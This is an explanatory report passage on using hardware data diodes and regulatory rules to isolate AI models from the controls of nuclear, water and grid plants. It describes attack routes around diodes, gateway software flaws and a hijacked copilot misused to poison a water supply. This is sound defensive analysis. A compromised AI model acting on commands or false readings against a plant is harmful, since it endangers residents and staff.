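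The same draft allows exceptions where a device at a lower level needs to start communication with a protected device at a higher one. The plant should block everything by default and permit only exceptions that it has fully justified and analysed for risk. This provision is hard to reconcile with strictly one-way flow out of levels 4 and 3. It makes most sense for protected systems at the lower levels, such as emergency communications, but an owner could try to use it to justify an inward path elsewhere. Anyone relying on a nuclear plant's one-way design should therefore ask to see its list of exceptions.

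The NRC also says that a diode alone doesn't satisfy the rule, partly because malicious software can arrive by other routes, such as portable media. The plant still needs measures to detect an unauthorized change to a protected device and restore the device before harm results.

To find overlooked connections, staff should start at each protected device and trace its links outward, following the cables on foot where possible. This would have been a good way to find both the consultant's line and the two-way link at Hatch.

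### What plants have committed to

Regulatory guides aren't binding. Each plant writes its own cybersecurity plan, the NRC approves it, and inspectors check the plant against it. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026), 54 of the 55 operating plants based their plans on NEI 08-09, Revision 6, a template that the industry's trade body published in April 2010. The other plant used the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71. Both documents contain 147 security controls.

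| Document | Does it bind the plant? | One-way flow |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 73.54 | Yes | No mention |
| Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1 (2022 draft) | No, other methods are acceptable with good reasons | Outward only from levels 4 and 3, preferably through hardware |
| The plant's approved plan | Yes | Depends on the plan |

An outsider can't infer from the template's popularity that 54 plants have diodes. The Inspector General describes the plants' critical systems as isolated from external networks, including the internet. This could mean that a system has no external connection or that its only connection sends data out. An AI supplier needs to know which, because a model can't read data from a system with no connection.

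The plants had to submit their plans by 23 November 2009 and took years to carry them out. The NRC didn't begin its final round of inspections, which checked full implementation, until 2017.

Since 2022, NRC inspectors have found hundreds of deficiencies at operating plants. The Inspector General still judged the inspection programme fundamentally robust, but found its guidance so unclear that inspectors and plants interpreted it differently. An inspection allows about 70 hours of inspectors' time on site, which is less than half an hour for each of 147 controls. Inspectors therefore choose a sample of systems and request documents months in advance, including descriptions of the network's defences.

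The interval between inspections also grew from two years to three in 2026, and each team now has one contractor instead of two. If a plant connects an AI system to its data the week after an inspection, up to three years could pass before an NRC team looks at the connection. The plant's own evaluation is therefore the main check on it. A diode helps because it stays one-way between inspections.

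Lee and colleagues note that the NRC reviews the safety of new digital control systems before approving them, but evaluates their cybersecurity after installation. A plant may then have to add security equipment or even redesign the system. Lee and colleagues cite the use of a hardware diode as one question that the NRC and plants need to settle at the right time. For an AI project, that means before the plant chooses a product, since many products don't work without a reply from the plant.

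### A pump reading on its way to an AI model

Suppose a company with several reactors wants an AI model to detect wear in the pumps that feed water to its steam generators. The model runs at a fleet monitoring centre, where specialists watch equipment at all the plants. One pump has a bearing temperature of 71°C.

1. A server at level 4 collects the reading from the pump's control system and adds the time and a quality mark.
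2. A gateway sends it across a diode to the plant historian at level 3. The historian can't send a request or an acknowledgement back.
3. Another gateway copies it across a second diode to a replica historian at level 2.
4. The monitoring centre at level 1 queries the replica through a firewall, and the model compares 71°C with the pump's past temperatures at the same speed.
5. If the model predicts a failure, a specialist calls the plant. The plant's staff decide whether to inspect the pump.

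The prediction reaches the plant only through a person.

Two diodes in series add little delay. If both gateways use the same settings as the one at the water works, a reading arrives in less than five seconds even when both links have to repair a loss. This is fast enough to detect wear that develops over weeks. If packet losses are independent, two links lose data about twice as often as one, so the earlier estimate rises from one lost block in 84 days to one in 42 days.

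A failure of the first link is harder to notice than the failure of a single diode. If the diode between levels 4 and 3 stops working, the second gateway keeps running and may report that its own connection is working. Both gateways therefore have to pass on the original time of the reading, because a new time stamp from the second gateway would make an old value look new.

Adding a measurement also takes more work, because staff have to configure both gateways and, if the change affects a protected system, evaluate it first. A data team should probably ask for a broad set of readings at the start, unless some of them are sensitive.

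The design limits damage across the fleet. An intruder who took over the monitoring centre could corrupt its data and mislead its specialists, but could not send anything to the plants over the outward-only links. Two-way links might let the intruder reach every connected plant, much as the attacker in Poland used one hacked wind farm to reach other sites.

The company could also run the model at level 3. The model would receive readings sooner, and the diode above level 3 would still keep it from reaching the pump's controls. But the company couldn't use a language model in the cloud, and a hijacked model might damage the plant's records because it would share a level with the plant historian. Level 2 or lower is better for a task that tolerates a five-second delay.

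Some AI systems at a nuclear plant don't need this chain. A document assistant, like the one at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, works from material such as manuals and procedures, not live plant data. Staff can copy this material to a server outside the protected levels, which makes the assistant one of the easiest AI uses to separate from the reactor. Condition monitoring, which includes the pump model, does need recent measurements. The Hatch computer did a simple version of this job, and its accident shows why the direction of the data link matters even for software that only monitors.

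### A new rule for advanced reactors

On 30 March 2026, the NRC published Part 53, a licensing framework meant to suit many kinds of reactor. Existing US rules developed around large reactors cooled by ordinary water. An owner who licenses a plant under Part 53 can follow either 10 CFR 73.54 or a new cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.110.

The new rule starts from what an attack could cause, rather than from the functions that a system serves, as the old rule does. Under the new rule, the owner has to protect against attacks that could cause either a release of radioactive material that exceeds the dose limits for people off site or the failure of digital systems that the plant needs for its physical security. The strength of the protection depends on how serious the consequences could be.

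In its guide to the new rule, the NRC recommends a three-tier analysis. The owner first looks at the whole facility and asks whether an attack could cause an accident or help an intruder get in. If it could, the owner works out which functions an attacker would have to disrupt, and then how the attacker could reach the systems that perform them. The owner can stop as soon as the analysis shows that an attack can't cause either result.

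At a conventional plant, the feedwater pump's controls may need protection under 73.54 because the pump is connected to radiological safety. If a small reactor can cool itself indefinitely with every pump stopped, an attacker who takes over the pump can halt electricity production but can't cause a radioactive release. Under 73.110, the owner of such a reactor might not have to protect the pump's controls at all, provided that the attack doesn't affect physical security. Installing a one-way link there would then be a business decision.

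This is a reasonable way to spend a limited security budget, but it depends on the analysis being right. An attacker can combine failures that designers treated as separate, or change several settings at once. The analysis can also become outdated, so the NRC wants owners to evaluate later changes even at a plant where the original analysis found that no attack could lead to either result. Connecting an AI system to a reactor's controls would be a good reason to repeat the analysis.

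One-way links have a smaller role in the new guidance. The draft for Regulatory Guide 5.71 allows only outward flow from levels 4 and 3. The new guide, for 73.110, has no fixed levels and says data diodes "may be used" to keep a network from extending beyond its physical boundary. For the most critical systems, it favours simple zones with few functions because unusual behaviour is easier to notice in them. It also suggests that a formal security model could make the design easier to verify. Non-interference is one such model, and a diode is much easier to check against it than a firewall is.

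Designers can build one-way links into new reactors from the beginning. Sandia National Laboratories' *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026) places systems in zones according to the importance of their functions, and says this work can begin while engineers are designing the plant's systems. At that stage, designers can provide separate sensors or spare outputs for monitoring, so that an AI model's data doesn't have to pass through equipment that also carries commands.

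### A choice for existing plants

Existing plants may soon be able to follow the new rule too. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed a broad revision of nuclear security rules, following a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens. An accompanying NRC draft guide, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), would extend 73.110 to plants licensed under the older frameworks. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) page also lists a draft second revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71, so the NRC evidently expects some plants to stay with the old rule.

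In 2014, the industry group NEI petitioned the NRC to limit which systems 73.54 covers, and the NRC (2021) refused seven years later. The proposal could give plants that switch much of what NEI asked for, because systems that can't contribute to a serious release or a security failure would no longer need the same protection.

The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. That estimate also covers unrelated changes, such as new drug-testing rules, so it doesn't show how much plants would save on cybersecurity. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the proposal would let owners greatly weaken their defences against terrorist attacks and is meant to save them money. The NRC says the proposal would maintain strong protection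 while concentrating on credible threats.

The practical effect on one-way links may be modest at first, because a plant that already has diodes has paid for them and built its procedures around them, and would gain little by removing them. The choice matters more when a plant replaces old equipment or adds a data connection. For example, an owner who wants an AI system to adjust the steam plant might argue under 73.110 that a two-way link there can't endanger the public. That argument would be harder to make under a plan that allows data to flow only outward.

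The old rule still applies to existing plants in late 2026. In May, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a policy group that tracks the NRC's rulemaking, listed 11 January 2027 as the planned publication date for the final version. Such dates can change, as when a proposed rule on packaging moved from June in the May list to July in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) list two months later.

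Guidance outside the NRC is changing too. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electricity industry, describes a planned guide based on international standards that should work with any regulator and any type of reactor, including old ones with major digital upgrades. This would help designers who sell abroad. A history of nuclear cybersecurity by Drake (2026), a network engineer at Sandia, includes guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (NSS 17-T) and a Canadian standard (CSA N290.7:21). A designer who has to satisfy several regulators can avoid some confusion by specifying exactly which links must never carry a signal inward, rather than relying on one country's level number.

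### Remote and autonomous reactors

Developers of small reactors hope to run some of them with few or no operators on site. A single one-way link would not be enough for remote operation, because an operator in another city has to send commands as well as receive measurements.

In its guide for 73.110, the NRC accepts that remote access, control or monitoring may be necessary. The owner has to state the conditions for it and ensure that an attacker can't use the wired or wireless connection at any stage of an attack that leads to a release or an intrusion. Remote monitoring can meet this requirement with a diode, but remote control can't because its commands have to travel inward.

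A designer could still use a diode for part of the plant. Suppose a small reactor has an independent safety system that measures temperature and shuts the reactor down if it gets too hot. The safety system sends its measurements out through a diode and accepts nothing from the network. The ordinary control system, in another zone, accepts commands from the remote operators. An attacker who takes over the remote control room can change the reactor's power or stop it, but can't tell the safety system to ignore a high temperature.

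The safety case for the two-way link then depends on the safety system being able to handle any sequence of commands the control system can carry out. If some sequence could cause damage before the shutdown takes effect, the designer has to remove those commands or limit how quickly they act. The remaining risk is mainly to the electricity supply, which may still matter a great deal to a remote town or a hospital with no other source of power.

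Autonomous operation can need less inward communication than remote control. If software at the site runs the reactor, the owner can watch it through a diode and send staff when something goes wrong. But the reactor may still need outside information, such as how much electricity the grid needs, and its software will need updates.

If an AI model runs the reactor, a one-way link is most useful between the safety system and the model. The model can then use the safety system's measurements but can't change that system's limits or stop it from acting.

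Security monitoring raises a similar conflict. The NRC suggests that a plant could have a cybersecurity operations centre, possibly with automated responses to attacks, but warns that the centre's connections could give attackers a way in. A one-way feed removes that path and still lets the centre detect an attack, but the centre can't disconnect an infected computer, so somebody at the site has to. At a reactor without permanent staff, the owner has to choose between a local automatic response, a two-way link for the centre, and a delay while somebody travels to the site.

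The NRC says its cybersecurity staff are preparing for subjects including AI, cloud computing and autonomous operations. Until it publishes more specific guidance, a developer who wants remote control has to justify each inward path. Keeping the safety system behind hardware that only lets data out should make this much easier, because the developer can show that none of those paths reaches the safety system.

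## What guidance and rules outside nuclear power ask for

A water company that wants to connect an AI system to its plant gets much looser instructions than the owner of a nuclear reactor. Most of the government guidance is voluntary. The North American electricity grid has binding cybersecurity standards, which don't require one-way hardware but give utilities a good reason to buy it.

### Advice on AI from nine agencies

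The most direct advice is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out, or a broker passes it on, "without granting persistent inbound access". For data that goes on to a business network, it recommends one-way transfer and a buffer that staff can audit. A replica historian in a DMZ fits this description. But CISA doesn't specify what should enforce the direction, so a firewall that lets the plant connect out to the replica would probably satisfy the advice as well as a diode would. Because the wording covers only "persistent" access, it also doesn't exclude temporary inbound access, such as a supervised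 maintenance session.

CISA also suggests sending only the values or summaries that the AI system needs. For example, the works could send an hourly average chlorine level instead of every reading. One reason is that measurements can reveal how a plant operates, and a model trained on them may retain that information for a long time. An hourly average can hide a short fault, so the works could copy the raw readings to the replica in the DMZ and send only summaries to the cloud.

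CISA is firmer about language models, warning that they can make up plausible but false information and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Safety here means physical safety. A language model could summarize the alarms after a chlorine leak, but it shouldn't decide whether to shut off the supply. CISA expects plants to use language models mainly on business networks, possibly with data exported from the plant, and to use smaller predictive models closer to the equipment.

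CISA wants plants to limit AI control of equipment without a human in the loop, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If a system only gives advice, staff can use their existing change-approval process for its recommendations. If the copilot suggests a higher chlorine set-point, an operator would need the same approval as for any other change to the dose.

This oversight works only if people take the recommendations seriously, so CISA tells owners to compare a model's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 20 pumps every day, each pump fails once in five years, and 1% of the checks give a false alarm. The staff would get 73 false alarms a year for four real failures, and they may well start to ignore the model.

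Some of the advice is hard to combine with a one-way link. CISA prefers that the AI system's performance be shown on the operators' existing screens. If the model runs outside the control network, its results have to travel back into that network to reach those screens. A separate screen avoids this but gives operators one more thing to watch.

CISA also wants logs to identify the AI system separately from any user, which is a reason to give a copilot its own account on the replica. Owners should ask equipment vendors whether built-in AI features work without a continuous internet connection and whether the owner can turn them off. A controller that sends queries to its vendor's cloud needs a two-way link, even if the historian has a diode.

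### When the NCSC and NIST suggest a diode

In January 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published more detailed advice on network links, *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, with many of the same partners. The document describes goals, not minimum requirements. The NCSC wants plants to open all connections from the inside. If someone outside, such as a vendor providing support, needs to reach the equipment, the connection should go through a broker in a DMZ.

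The NCSC recommends almost exactly the replica design for sharing operational data. The plant copies its historian to the DMZ over a one-way transfer, and business systems query the copy through a web interface with strong authentication. The NCSC says analytics systems should "observe and analyse, not command or alter operations". Its principles don't set separate rules for AI, but an AI model that forecasts chlorine demand is clearly an analytics system.

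The NCSC accepts enforcing the one-way transfer in software. The simplest form uses a protocol such as UDP and network rules that allow only outbound traffic, so the firewall can block everything from outside, including replies. The works could run gateway software on both sides of such a firewall and later replace the firewall with a diode.

As long as the firewall's rules are correct, this arrangement blocks messages from the AI system as completely as a diode does. For high-threat or high-risk sites, the NCSC suggests considering hardware to enforce the one-way flow, so that a configuration mistake can't make the link two-way. It advises against carrying ordinary requests and replies over a pair of diodes, one in each direction, with only software checking what comes in.

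Hardware has another advantage during an attack. The NCSC says a plant may be able to cut its other links and keep a diode running, possibly with extra checks that the exported values are within the expected range. Island mode in IEC 62443, by contrast, stops outgoing data too. With the diode running, the copilot at the works would keep receiving data during an emergency, when staff might particularly need help interpreting it.

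NIST lists one-way hardware as an alternative to a firewall but is less specific about when to choose it. Its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) describes firewalls as typically the primary mechanism for protecting OT devices and recommends making their outbound rules as strict as their inbound ones. The guide is voluntary for private companies.

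The current NIST guide was also written before most plants had to consider AI copilots. NIST began a fourth revision in January 2026, and its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes new or expanded guidance on AI, machine learning and cloud services. A plant contract that requires compliance with the NIST guide should therefore name the revision.

### France's four classes

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, ties its advice to how much harm an attack could do. ANSSI's *Cybersecurity of Industrial Control Systems* (2025) sorts systems into four classes by their worst possible effects on people, the environment and the economy. The class is the highest level that any possible event reaches on any of these scales:

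$$\text{Class} = \max_{i,r}\ \text{Level}_i(r)$$

Here *r* is an event, such as a wrong chlorine dose, and *i* is a type of harm. ANSSI's *La cybersécurité des systèmes industriels* (2025) sets out the measures for each class, including how data should reach the business network.

| Class | Worst harm to people | People seriously affected by a loss of service | Sending data to the business network |
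|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An accident that needs medical treatment or time off work | 10,000 | One-way flow, with a firewall at the boundary |
| 2 | Permanent disability | 100,000 | One-way flow, controlled at least by a firewall |
| 3 | One death | 1 million | One-way flow, controlled at least by a one-way gateway |
| 4 | Several deaths | 10 million | One-way flow, which an ANSSI-approved diode can enforce |

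If the works supplies 50,000 people, an interruption to the water supply might by itself put the works in class 1. But a dangerous dose of chlorine could kill several people, so the chlorine dosing system belongs in class 4. The works can divide its equipment into zones and classify them separately, which could leave the sludge pumps in a lower class.

Installing a firewall or a diode doesn't lower the class, because ANSSI assesses the harm before considering security measures. A physical limit might lower it, for example if the dosing pump were too small to deliver a dangerous dose whatever command it received.

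ANSSI's 2014 method also used the likelihood of an attack to set a system's class. Adding security lowered the likelihood and therefore the class, which could then reduce the security required. Owners often held the likelihood constant to avoid this loop, and too many systems ended up in the highest class. The new method leaves likelihood to a separate risk analysis.

It also treats an attack on one of many identical, networked systems as an attack on all of them, so small systems can be put in a high class if there are enough of them. The Polish attacks support this approach, since the same weakness let the attacker into at least 30 wind and solar farms.

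For class 2, a firewall can provide what ANSSI calls one-way flow, even though an ordinary firewall lets replies back in. The one-way gateway for class 3 doesn't have to contain a diode, and even for class 4 a diode is only one option. The alternative combines one-way control, a check on the source of the data and a step that extracts the data from its original protocol. In ANSSI's diagrams, the diode symbol stands for the one-way function, not a particular device.

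ANSSI is much stricter about traffic in the other direction, and rules out any flow from the business network to a class 4 system. A copilot on that network could receive chlorine readings, but neither it nor anyone else there could send data to the dosing system. For classes 2 and 3, ANSSI allows inward flows with several checks.

These recommendations aren't binding unless a regulation makes them so. ANSSI wrote the measures for recently installed systems and expects some older plants to need exceptions, which owners should record and review regularly. It also recommends that a qualified outside body check systems in classes 3 and 4.

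### How the electricity grid rewards one-way links

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the high-voltage grid and the power stations that supply it. The standards become mandatory in the United States when FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves them. Many requirements depend on whether a system has "external routable connectivity", which means access from outside its security perimeter through a "bi-directional routable protocol connection" (definition quoted in Alrich, 2017). A routable protocol, such as the internet protocol, can carry data from one network to another.

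A link through a diode isn't bidirectional, so under this definition it doesn't give a substation external routable connectivity. NERC had explained in an earlier compliance notice when a hardware-enforced one-way link counts as non-routable, according to T&D World's *NERC Recognizes Security of Unidirectional Communications*.

Jensen (2021), in *Why Consider Data Diodes for Substations?*, reports that many substations of the Western Area Power Administration, a federal utility, had no external routable connectivity, and that adding it would have brought 37 more CIP requirements for the equipment there. The utility planned to test diodes as a way to get line fault records, precisely timed grid measurements and security monitoring data out of the substations without taking on those requirements.

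An AI model that locates line faults could use the same data. The utility would have to meet the extra requirements if it used an ordinary two-way connection, but could avoid them with a diode. The team that wants the model therefore has a financial reason to choose a diode, even if nobody on it is worried about an attack.

However, some of the requirements that a utility avoids by using a diode might also have helped against an intruder who got in another way, such as through an infected laptop. The utility should still check which of them are worth adopting.

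FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approves 11 modified CIP standards, along with four new and 18 modified definitions, to give utilities more flexibility to use virtual machines. More virtual machines could mean more boundaries that a diode can't protect. The changes take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). A utility that buys a diode to avoid requirements should check how the definitions will apply to it after that date.

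Another rule from March 2026 concerns low-impact systems, whose failure would do the least harm to the grid. The new version of one standard requires sites with external routable connectivity to protect remote users' login details and detect malicious traffic (Federal Register, 2026). These controls address weaknesses like those at the Polish wind farms. They may also give smaller sites that only need to send data out a reason to consider diodes.

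### The documents compared

| Document | Legal force | Sector | One-way hardware | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners, 2025 | Voluntary | Critical infrastructure | Recommends one-way transfer but doesn't specify hardware | No safety decisions by language models; humans involved in control |
| NCSC and partners, 2026 | Voluntary goals | All OT, especially essential services | Worth considering at high-threat or high-risk sites | No separate rules; analytics should not give commands |
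| Stouffer and colleagues, 2023 | Guidance for US federal agencies; voluntary for companies | All OT | An alternative to firewalls | Little so far; more proposed for the next revision |
| ANSSI, 2025 | Recommendations, unless a regulation makes them binding | All industrial systems | One option for class 4 | Link rules treat AI like other business software |
| NERC CIP standards | Mandatory | North American power grid | Not required, but can reduce other requirements | Connectivity test is the same for AI as for other software |

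### Should regulators require hardware?

None of these documents requires a diode at a plant that gives an AI system read-only access. The best argument for requiring one is that the plant's owner doesn't bear all the harm from an attack. If an attacker hijacks a water plant's copilot and uses it to poison a town's supply, the residents suffer far more than the water company. An owner who considers only the company's losses may accept a risk that the residents would not.

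ANSSI's experience also shows that risk assessments can be unreliable. An assessor can justify a cheaper design by lowering the estimated likelihood of an attack, and the estimate is hard to disprove. An inspector can much more easily check whether a link's hardware can send a signal inward.

Coleman, an executive at the diode maker Owl Cyber Defense, argues that physical enforcement is better because people can bypass or misconfigure software. Owl benefits if plants agree, but the Polish intruder who added a firewall rule to allow all traffic is a good example of the problem.

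Requiring a diode on every link would still be a mistake. Many industrial links have to carry commands, and a plant might add a poorly protected modem to get around the requirement. This objection is much weaker for a link that only supplies data to an AI system, because such a link has no legitimate commands to carry.

Cost is a more serious objection. Most community water systems in the United States are tiny, and a small utility may have more urgent problems to fix. But a mandate limited to the large systems, which are less than 1% of the total, would protect many people without burdening most utilities. ANSSI's classes would be a better basis for a mandate than size, which is only a rough guide to danger, because they start from the possible harm.

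A rule that names a product can also become outdated. ANSSI describes functions rather than products, partly to suit many kinds of equipment, and the NCSC wants regulators to update the designs they prescribe and retire old ones. A regulator could instead require that no signal can travel inward over the link. This requirement would exclude ordinary firewalls but allow new kinds of one-way hardware.

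Old plants would need exceptions to a diode rule, and it matters who grants them. FERC addressed concerns about a phrase in the new CIP standards, "per system capability", that would have let exceptions take effect without separate approval. If owners could exempt themselves in the same way, those with the oldest and weakest equipment might be the first to do so.

The case for a mandate is therefore strongest for links that only export data from systems where an attack could kill people, which means at least ANSSI's classes 3 and 4. The rule should also make owners look for other routes into those systems. Otherwise, an owner could buy a diode and pass an inspection while the system remained exposed. For less dangerous equipment, a risk assessment is probably enough, and regulators could encourage hardware for it by reducing other requirements, as the CIP standards do. At the works, the mandate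 would cover the link from the chlorine dosing system. The company could choose a firewall for the sludge pumps if they were in a separate zone with no route to the dosing system.

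## What can still reach the plant when the link is one-way

A diode blocks traffic in one direction on one link. Attackers can still use the plant's other connections, and some threats need no connection into the plant. For example, a copilot with wrong data can give bad advice, which an operator may then carry out by hand.

Waterfall Security (2023) advertises that its WF-500 gateway "Protects absolutely from online cyber attacks" from business networks or the internet, but the company makes a much narrower claim in the product's security target.

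### The exact guarantee

Waterfall Security's *Waterfall Unidirectional Security Gateway WF-500 V2 Security Target* (2023) gives the product one objective, which is to let information flow through it only from the sending network to the receiving network. As with the Fox diode, the claim holds only if no other channel connects the two networks and the site controls access to the hardware, which here includes the fibre. It also depends on the people with access not trying to defeat the gateway.

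At the water treatment works, this means that no message from the DMZ can reach the control zone over the historian link, even if an attacker controls every computer in the DMZ. This guarantee is strong, but it covers only that link. The evaluation doesn't test the contractor's remote connection or the USB ports because it assumes that no such routes exist, which is true of few real plants.

The evaluation excludes the fibre as well as the servers and their software, which are usually excluded. Waterfall Security makes the buyer responsible for ensuring that data arrives and for filtering it so that it can't harm the receiving network. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the readings are true or who sees them after they leave the plant.

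### Other ways into the control network

Adding layers of defence to one route makes that route harder to attack, but every other route still adds to the attacker's chance of getting in. Suppose the yearly chance of a break-in is 2% over the historian link, 1% through remote maintenance, 1% on portable media, 0.5% on a vendor's laptop and 0.5% over a wireless link. If these are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is 4.9%. A diode on the historian link lowers it to 3.0%. The figures are invented, but they show how more than half of a plant's risk can remain after it installs a diode.

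Remote maintenance deserves the most attention, because its purpose is to let someone outside change the equipment. Even gateway makers sell products for it. Waterfall Security's *Technology You Can Trust* describes a "Secure Bypass" that gives trusted insiders remote access. Waterfall also lists the controls in ON 104, a Norwegian offshore guideline, including multi-factor login, minimal permissions, time limits, explicit approval and logging. A password-only portal like the one at the large Polish heat and power company would not meet the multi-factor control.

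The controls help less if an attacker has taken over the vendor's own computer, because the attacker can use the session after the vendor logs in normally and with approval. Unplugging the connection when the vendor isn't using it limits the exposure. If the vendor works on the plant for four hours a month, the connection is open about 0.5% of the time.

Portable media can carry malware into a plant with no network connections. NCC Group's *Private sector cyber resilience and the role of data diodes* (2016) gives the example of Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and could spread on USB sticks. A diode on a data link would not have stopped it, because it carried its instructions with it and needed no messages from outside.

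A diode reduces the number of USB sticks leaving a plant because data goes out over the link instead, but it may increase the number coming in because updates can no longer arrive that way. Plants usually respond by setting up a scanning station at the entrance and disabling USB ports on machines that don't need them. Scanners are best at finding known malware, and Stuxnet exploited Windows flaws that were unknown at the time. Staff can also compare each file with a fingerprint that the supplier publishes separately, which reveals changes made in transit but not those an attacker made at the supplier.

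A vendor's laptop can bring in the same malware and then connect directly to the PLCs. A laptop that the plant owns and keeps on site is safer, though some vendors' tools may run only on their own machines. After each visit, staff can compare the PLC programs with stored copies. This check can fail against a very skilled attacker. Stuxnet, for example, hid its changes from the engineering software.

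Wireless links are easy to overlook because there is no cable to follow. A radio survey finds many of them but can miss a modem that transmits once a day. The plant's phone bills may list a SIM card in a modem that the engineers have forgotten, but they won't list a SIM that the vendor pays for.

A forgotten cable can bypass a diode for years because everything keeps working. Story and den Besten's test equipment is a harmless example. Their two computers were connected by the diode, an Ethernet cable and the campus network. The researchers had to configure the computers to send the test data through the diode, and they watched the activity lights to confirm that it went that way.

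Readings that arrive outside the plant show only that some link works. Staff can check for other links by unplugging the gateway's fibre during planned maintenance. If new readings still reach the replica, they are taking another path. If they stop, there could still be a path that the gateway software doesn't use, so the plant also needs an inventory of its connections.

### Flaws in gateway products

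On 29 May 2026, Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, published a series of flaws in the server software of Waterfall's WF-500. vuln.today's *Wf 500* lists 17, which fall into three groups:

| Flaws | Affected server | What an attacker needed | What the flaws allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Both sides | Network access to the server's web interface, but no login | Mostly running commands; also bypassing the login and reading or deleting files |
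| 4 | Inside server (3) or outside server (1) | An administrator's login | Running commands |
| 3 | Outside server | Control of the inside server | Running code on the outside server |

None of these flaws let an attacker send anything inward through the diode. Nozomi Networks' *Out-of-bounds Read* (2026) describes an attack that uses one flaw in the last group to go from the sending server to the receiving server, which is the direction the link permits. vuln.today is wrong to describe this flaw as bypassing the one-way guarantee. CISA recorded no exploitation of it on the day it was disclosed, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-41278* (2026).

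The ten flaws that needed no login are more dangerous for the plant. Nozomi Networks' *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an OS Command* (2026) rates the severity of one of them at 9.3 out of 10. Nobody outside can open the inside server's web interface through the diode. But if the plant has put both servers on one management network, an attacker who takes over the outside server can reach the inside one through that network, bypassing the diode. The inside server can send requests to the PLCs.

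Separate management networks close this route but don't protect the inside server from an infected laptop in the control zone, so the server still needs updates. Version 7.10.0.0 fixed the web interface flaw rated 9.3 but not the out-of-bounds read, which version 7.10.1.0 fixed, so a plant that installed only the first update was still exposed to the second flaw. Staff have to bring updates to the inside server by another route, so it may well be the last server they update.

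The Fox diode's software has had similar problems. CISA's *Fox DataDiode Proxy Server CSRF Vulnerability* (2014) describes a flaw that let an attacker trick an administrator into changing the accounts on a proxy server. The attacker could then take over the proxy on the side they could already reach and stop the data. CISA noted that any remaining data would still flow in the direction set by the hardware.

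In July 2022, Ianis Bernard of NATO reported more flaws in the Fox software, which the maker fixed about six weeks later. NCC Group's *Software Vulnerability Report* (2023) describes them as access to files outside the intended folder and a way to crash the receiving side with a malformed packet. It stresses that no data could have leaked back. NVD's *CVE-2022-47526* (2023), the entry in the US vulnerability database, adds that an attacker could use the file flaw to run code on the outside server that receives the data. A buyer who read only the maker's report could therefore underestimate the risk to that server.

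A certificate doesn't rule out such flaws. OPSWAT (2024), for example, excludes the web interface, the configuration database and the connector from the evaluation of its optical diode. A plant should therefore treat the gateway's servers like any other servers, with their own firewall rules, updates and monitoring.

Installers can also make mistakes. A diode installed backwards is fairly easy to notice because no readings arrive. A cable that bypasses the diode and joins the two networks is more dangerous, because readings keep arriving and nobody has a reason to look. Waterfall's compact model holds both modules and both servers in one cabinet, with the connections between modules on the front panel. This makes a stray cable easy to see, but also easy to plug in. The works could label the cables by zone, photograph the panel after installation and check the panel against that photograph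 after every repair.

### A frozen tank level

The copilot can read a false value even when the diode works perfectly. Suppose the works has a treated-water tank that holds 1,000 cubic metres. At 14:00 the tank is half full, with 265 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 150 flowing out. The level in the replica freezes at 50%, while the real level rises by 11.5 percentage points an hour. By 18:00 the tank is 96% full, but the copilot still reads 50%.

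An operator asks the copilot whether to open a second inlet, which would add 200 cubic metres an hour. The copilot calculates that the tank has 500 cubic metres of free space and would take 95 minutes to fill, so it recommends opening the inlet. The tank actually has only 40 cubic metres left and would overflow in less than eight minutes.

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested language models on decisions like this one. They wrote 15 pairs of cases in which the same command is safe in one state of the equipment and unsafe in another. In one pair, the command opens a tank's inlet valve, and the tank's level is 50% in one case and 96% in the other.

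A model that receives only the command sees identical text in both cases. If it approves the command with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* in the safe case and 1 − *q* in the unsafe one. Its expected number of correct answers per pair is therefore

$$q + (1 - q) = 1$$

This is no better than guessing for any model, and a better copilot doesn't solve the problem if the replica lacks the tank level.

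When Taukoor and colleagues supplied the states and the safety rules, the best of four fairly small models got 13 of the 15 pairs right. They then swapped the two states in each pair, and the same model correctly reversed both answers in 14 pairs. A good model should change its answers when the state changes, but this also means the model will follow a false level as readily as a true one. Fifteen pairs are too few to measure how reliable such models are in general.

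The right control depends on why the level froze:

| Cause | Time stamp in the replica | Level the PLC reads | What reveals the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway stopped sending | 14:00 | 96% | A missing heartbeat |
| Someone falsified the value on the outside server | Current | 96% | A comparison with the plant's own data |
| The gauge is stuck | Current | 50% | A comparison with the flow meters |

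If the inside server sends a heartbeat message every ten seconds, the outside server can mark its values as stale after 30 seconds without one, and the copilot can refuse to use them. But the heartbeat shows only that the gateway is running, and it continues even if the gateway has lost contact with one PLC, so each reading also needs its own time stamp and quality flag.

A quality flag can mark a reading as bad when a gauge is disconnected or its signal is out of range. Every program that copies the reading has to copy the flag too, and the copilot has to check it. The flag doesn't help with a gauge stuck at 50%, because 50% is a valid level.

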